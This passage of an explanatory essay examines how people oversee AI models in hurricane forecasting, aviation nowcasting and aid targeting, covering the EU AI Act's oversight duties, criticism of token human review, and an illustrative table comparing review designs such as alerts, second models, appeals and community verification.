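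However, the forecasters accept slightly larger errors to avoid a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours, because officials planning an evacuation need a steady one. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track had the smallest average error but jumped around at first, while the official track moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A presentation on Hurricane Melissa in 2025 by NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, shows that accuracy and steadiness need not conflict. Four days before landfall, the official track was only 11 nautical miles off, though DeepMind's model was as good or slightly better over the whole storm.

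People can also correct a fault they know about. Local 10 reports that the European Centre's AI model underestimated hurricane winds so badly that it did worse than a simple forecast from historical averages. A forecaster who knew this could ignore its winds and still use its tracks. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applies to the model's single forecast but not to its ensemble. A forecaster who kept raising the winds in the corrected forecast out of habit would make it worse. Hogsett told the National Weather Service that AI systems change so quickly that their users must constantly work out why a model produced its result.

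Human forecasts can also miss most of the events that matter. *Physics-Informed Lightweight Machine Learning for Aviation Visibility Nowcasting Across Multiple Climatic Regimes* (2025) compared a machine-learning system with official airport forecasts three hours ahead. In Atlanta, the human forecasts caught 75 of 511 periods of low cloud or poor visibility, while the automated system caught 367. The paper attributes the gap to airport forecasters working within regulations and worrying about liability, while the system weighted misses and false alarms equally. The system may have caught more partly by issuing more alarms, but a forecaster who missed so many events would be a poor safety check on it.

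### When nobody has seen the event before

People also struggle to assess an unprecedented storm, since their experience comes from the same decades as the model's data. A reviewer who has seen a model succeed many times also has little reason to doubt it when it fails.

The 2025 Atlantic season was unusual but not unprecedented, with three Category 5 hurricanes. Official wind forecasts made 60 to 120 hours ahead had errors 40–50% larger than the average of the previous five years, and those made four and five days ahead tended to underestimate wind speeds. The errors of a basic statistical forecast also rose, by up to 90%, so the season itself was hard to predict. Human judgement helped, but forecasts were still less accurate than usual when the storms became extreme.

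People can still have an advantage if they have information that the model did not use. A forecaster may know from physics that very warm water and light winds aloft can strengthen a storm further, or may have a new reading from an aircraft inside it. Cangialosi and colleagues report that NHC track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in force, and the NHC believes this is because aircraft and other sources then provide more observations.

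It is therefore risky to close the older physics-based systems once an AI model does better on average. In the 2020 figures that Carbon Brief reproduces, two AI models did better than a physics-based one across all weather but worse on heat extremes, though the scoring may exaggerate that shortfall. If a weather service dropped the physics-based model, its forecasters would no longer see when the two kinds of model disagree, and could only compare AI models that had learned from the same data.

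An aid agency loses a similar check if it replaces its interviewers with a model. The savings are immediate, but when a drought or a price rise makes the old poverty scores wrong, no staff will have visited the homes to see the change. According to research that Green cites, automation can also weaken the skills people need to take over and make their remaining tasks harder.

### What the law requires

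Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these needs legal duties. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it in any particular case and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

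The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, so it would cover a phone-based poverty model that a European government used at home. It does not list weather forecasting or advice to farmers. It includes AI that serves as a safety component of a water supply, but probably not a flood forecast that only informs a public warning. The Act generally doesn't bind governments in Africa or Asia that use their own systems to choose recipients among their own people, though an aid agency based in the EU may have to comply.

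The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. An agency could train its staff and let them override the system, and still end up with the 68 errors in the first example. Green, writing when the Act was still a proposal, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight from around the world and found this weakness throughout. Some rules, including part of the EU's data protection law, apply only to decisions made "solely" by a machine, and he points out that a token human signature may be enough to avoid them.

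Green also argues that such rules can do harm. They reassure the public about a system that may be unfit for use, and they shift the blame for its mistakes from the leaders who bought it to the junior staff who approve its outputs. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but answered criticism by calling it only a second opinion.

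He would require agencies to justify a system in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. If people would trust a model only with frequent overrides, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. These rules would keep agencies from adopting some bad systems, but even a good model makes mistakes about individual families, who still need a way to correct them. Waiting for approval could also do harm in an emergency like Togo's.

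Weather services already do something similar without being legally required to. *AICON* describes the German forecasters' comparisons as essential before the model goes into full operation, because the service supports fire brigades, aviation and emergency response. It is also easier to judge a model over many months, with the outcomes known, than to decide whether today's forecast is wrong.

### Choosing what people check

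A reviewer who checks every case spends most of their time on outputs that are already right. Other designs send people fewer cases, with a higher share of errors. The table compares these designs using invented figures. It assumes the same 1,000 decisions with 50 errors, and the same reviewer, who corrects 40% of wrong outputs and reverses 4% of right ones. Appeals go to a separate office.

| Which cases a person checks | Number checked | Errors left |
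|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| Every case | 1,000 | 68 |
| Cases that an alert marks as unfamiliar | 100 | 41 |
| Cases where a second model disagrees, if the two models' errors are unrelated | 95 | 33 |
| Cases where a second model disagrees, if the models share half their errors | 50 | 41 |
| Appeals by people refused aid | About 5, plus any unjustified appeals | 46 |

In the third row, the alert is assumed to flag 100 cases, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Because 30% of the flagged cases are wrong, even this mediocre reviewer does more good than harm, and would probably do better with ten times as long for each file. But nobody reviews the other 20 errors. For example, an alert for unfamiliar inputs would miss a family whose phone records look ordinary but whose breadwinner has just died.

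A second model is most useful as a check when it fails for different reasons than the first. If two models are each wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only two or three cases, so comparing their answers will reveal nearly all of the first model's errors. If they share half their errors, the comparison will miss 25 of the 50. Two AI weather models trained on ERA5 may have many errors in common, as may two poverty models trained on the same survey. A physics-based forecast or a fresh household visit is a better check, even if it is less accurate on average.

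Appeals bring in facts that neither the model nor the reviewer had, but only from people who manage to appeal. People who wrongly received money won't. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are wrongful refusals. If 60% of those families learn they were refused, 60% of these know they can appeal, and 60% of these manage to file, the office will receive about five appeals. Even if it grants four of them and makes no new mistakes, 46 errors remain. Green likewise objects that after-the-fact review relies on people already harmed by a decision to ask for help, when they may lack the means or knowledge to do so.

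An agency can make appeals easier by telling each family in its own language why it was refused, accepting complaints in person, and continuing payments until it decides the appeal. Families without phones also need a way to apply, since only applicants receive a decision they can appeal.

In community verification, the agency reads out or posts a provisional list without waiting for a complaint, and residents point out people who are missing or who have died or moved away. Neighbours know about failed harvests and illnesses that no database contains. But they may favour relatives, exclude unpopular families or stay silent in front of a local leader, and a public list reveals who is poor. In Bangladesh, neighbourhood meetings were less accurate than the phone model at finding the households with the lowest consumption. It seems safer to treat residents' objections as a reason for a household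 visit than as the final decision.

Residents can also contribute before the model runs, by supplying the local knowledge that Debnath and Shuckburgh call for in *Biased artificial intelligence needs human help to avoid harmful climate action*. This is an untested proposal. Unlike case reviewers, though, residents who report that a bridge is out or a market has closed don't have to spot an error in a score, and they haven't yet seen a score that might influence them.

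Successful appeals can serve the same purpose if the agency records why it granted them. If most successful appeals from one district come from families who sold their animals during a drought, the model is probably missing that kind of loss, and the agency can send surveyors to similar families who never appealed.
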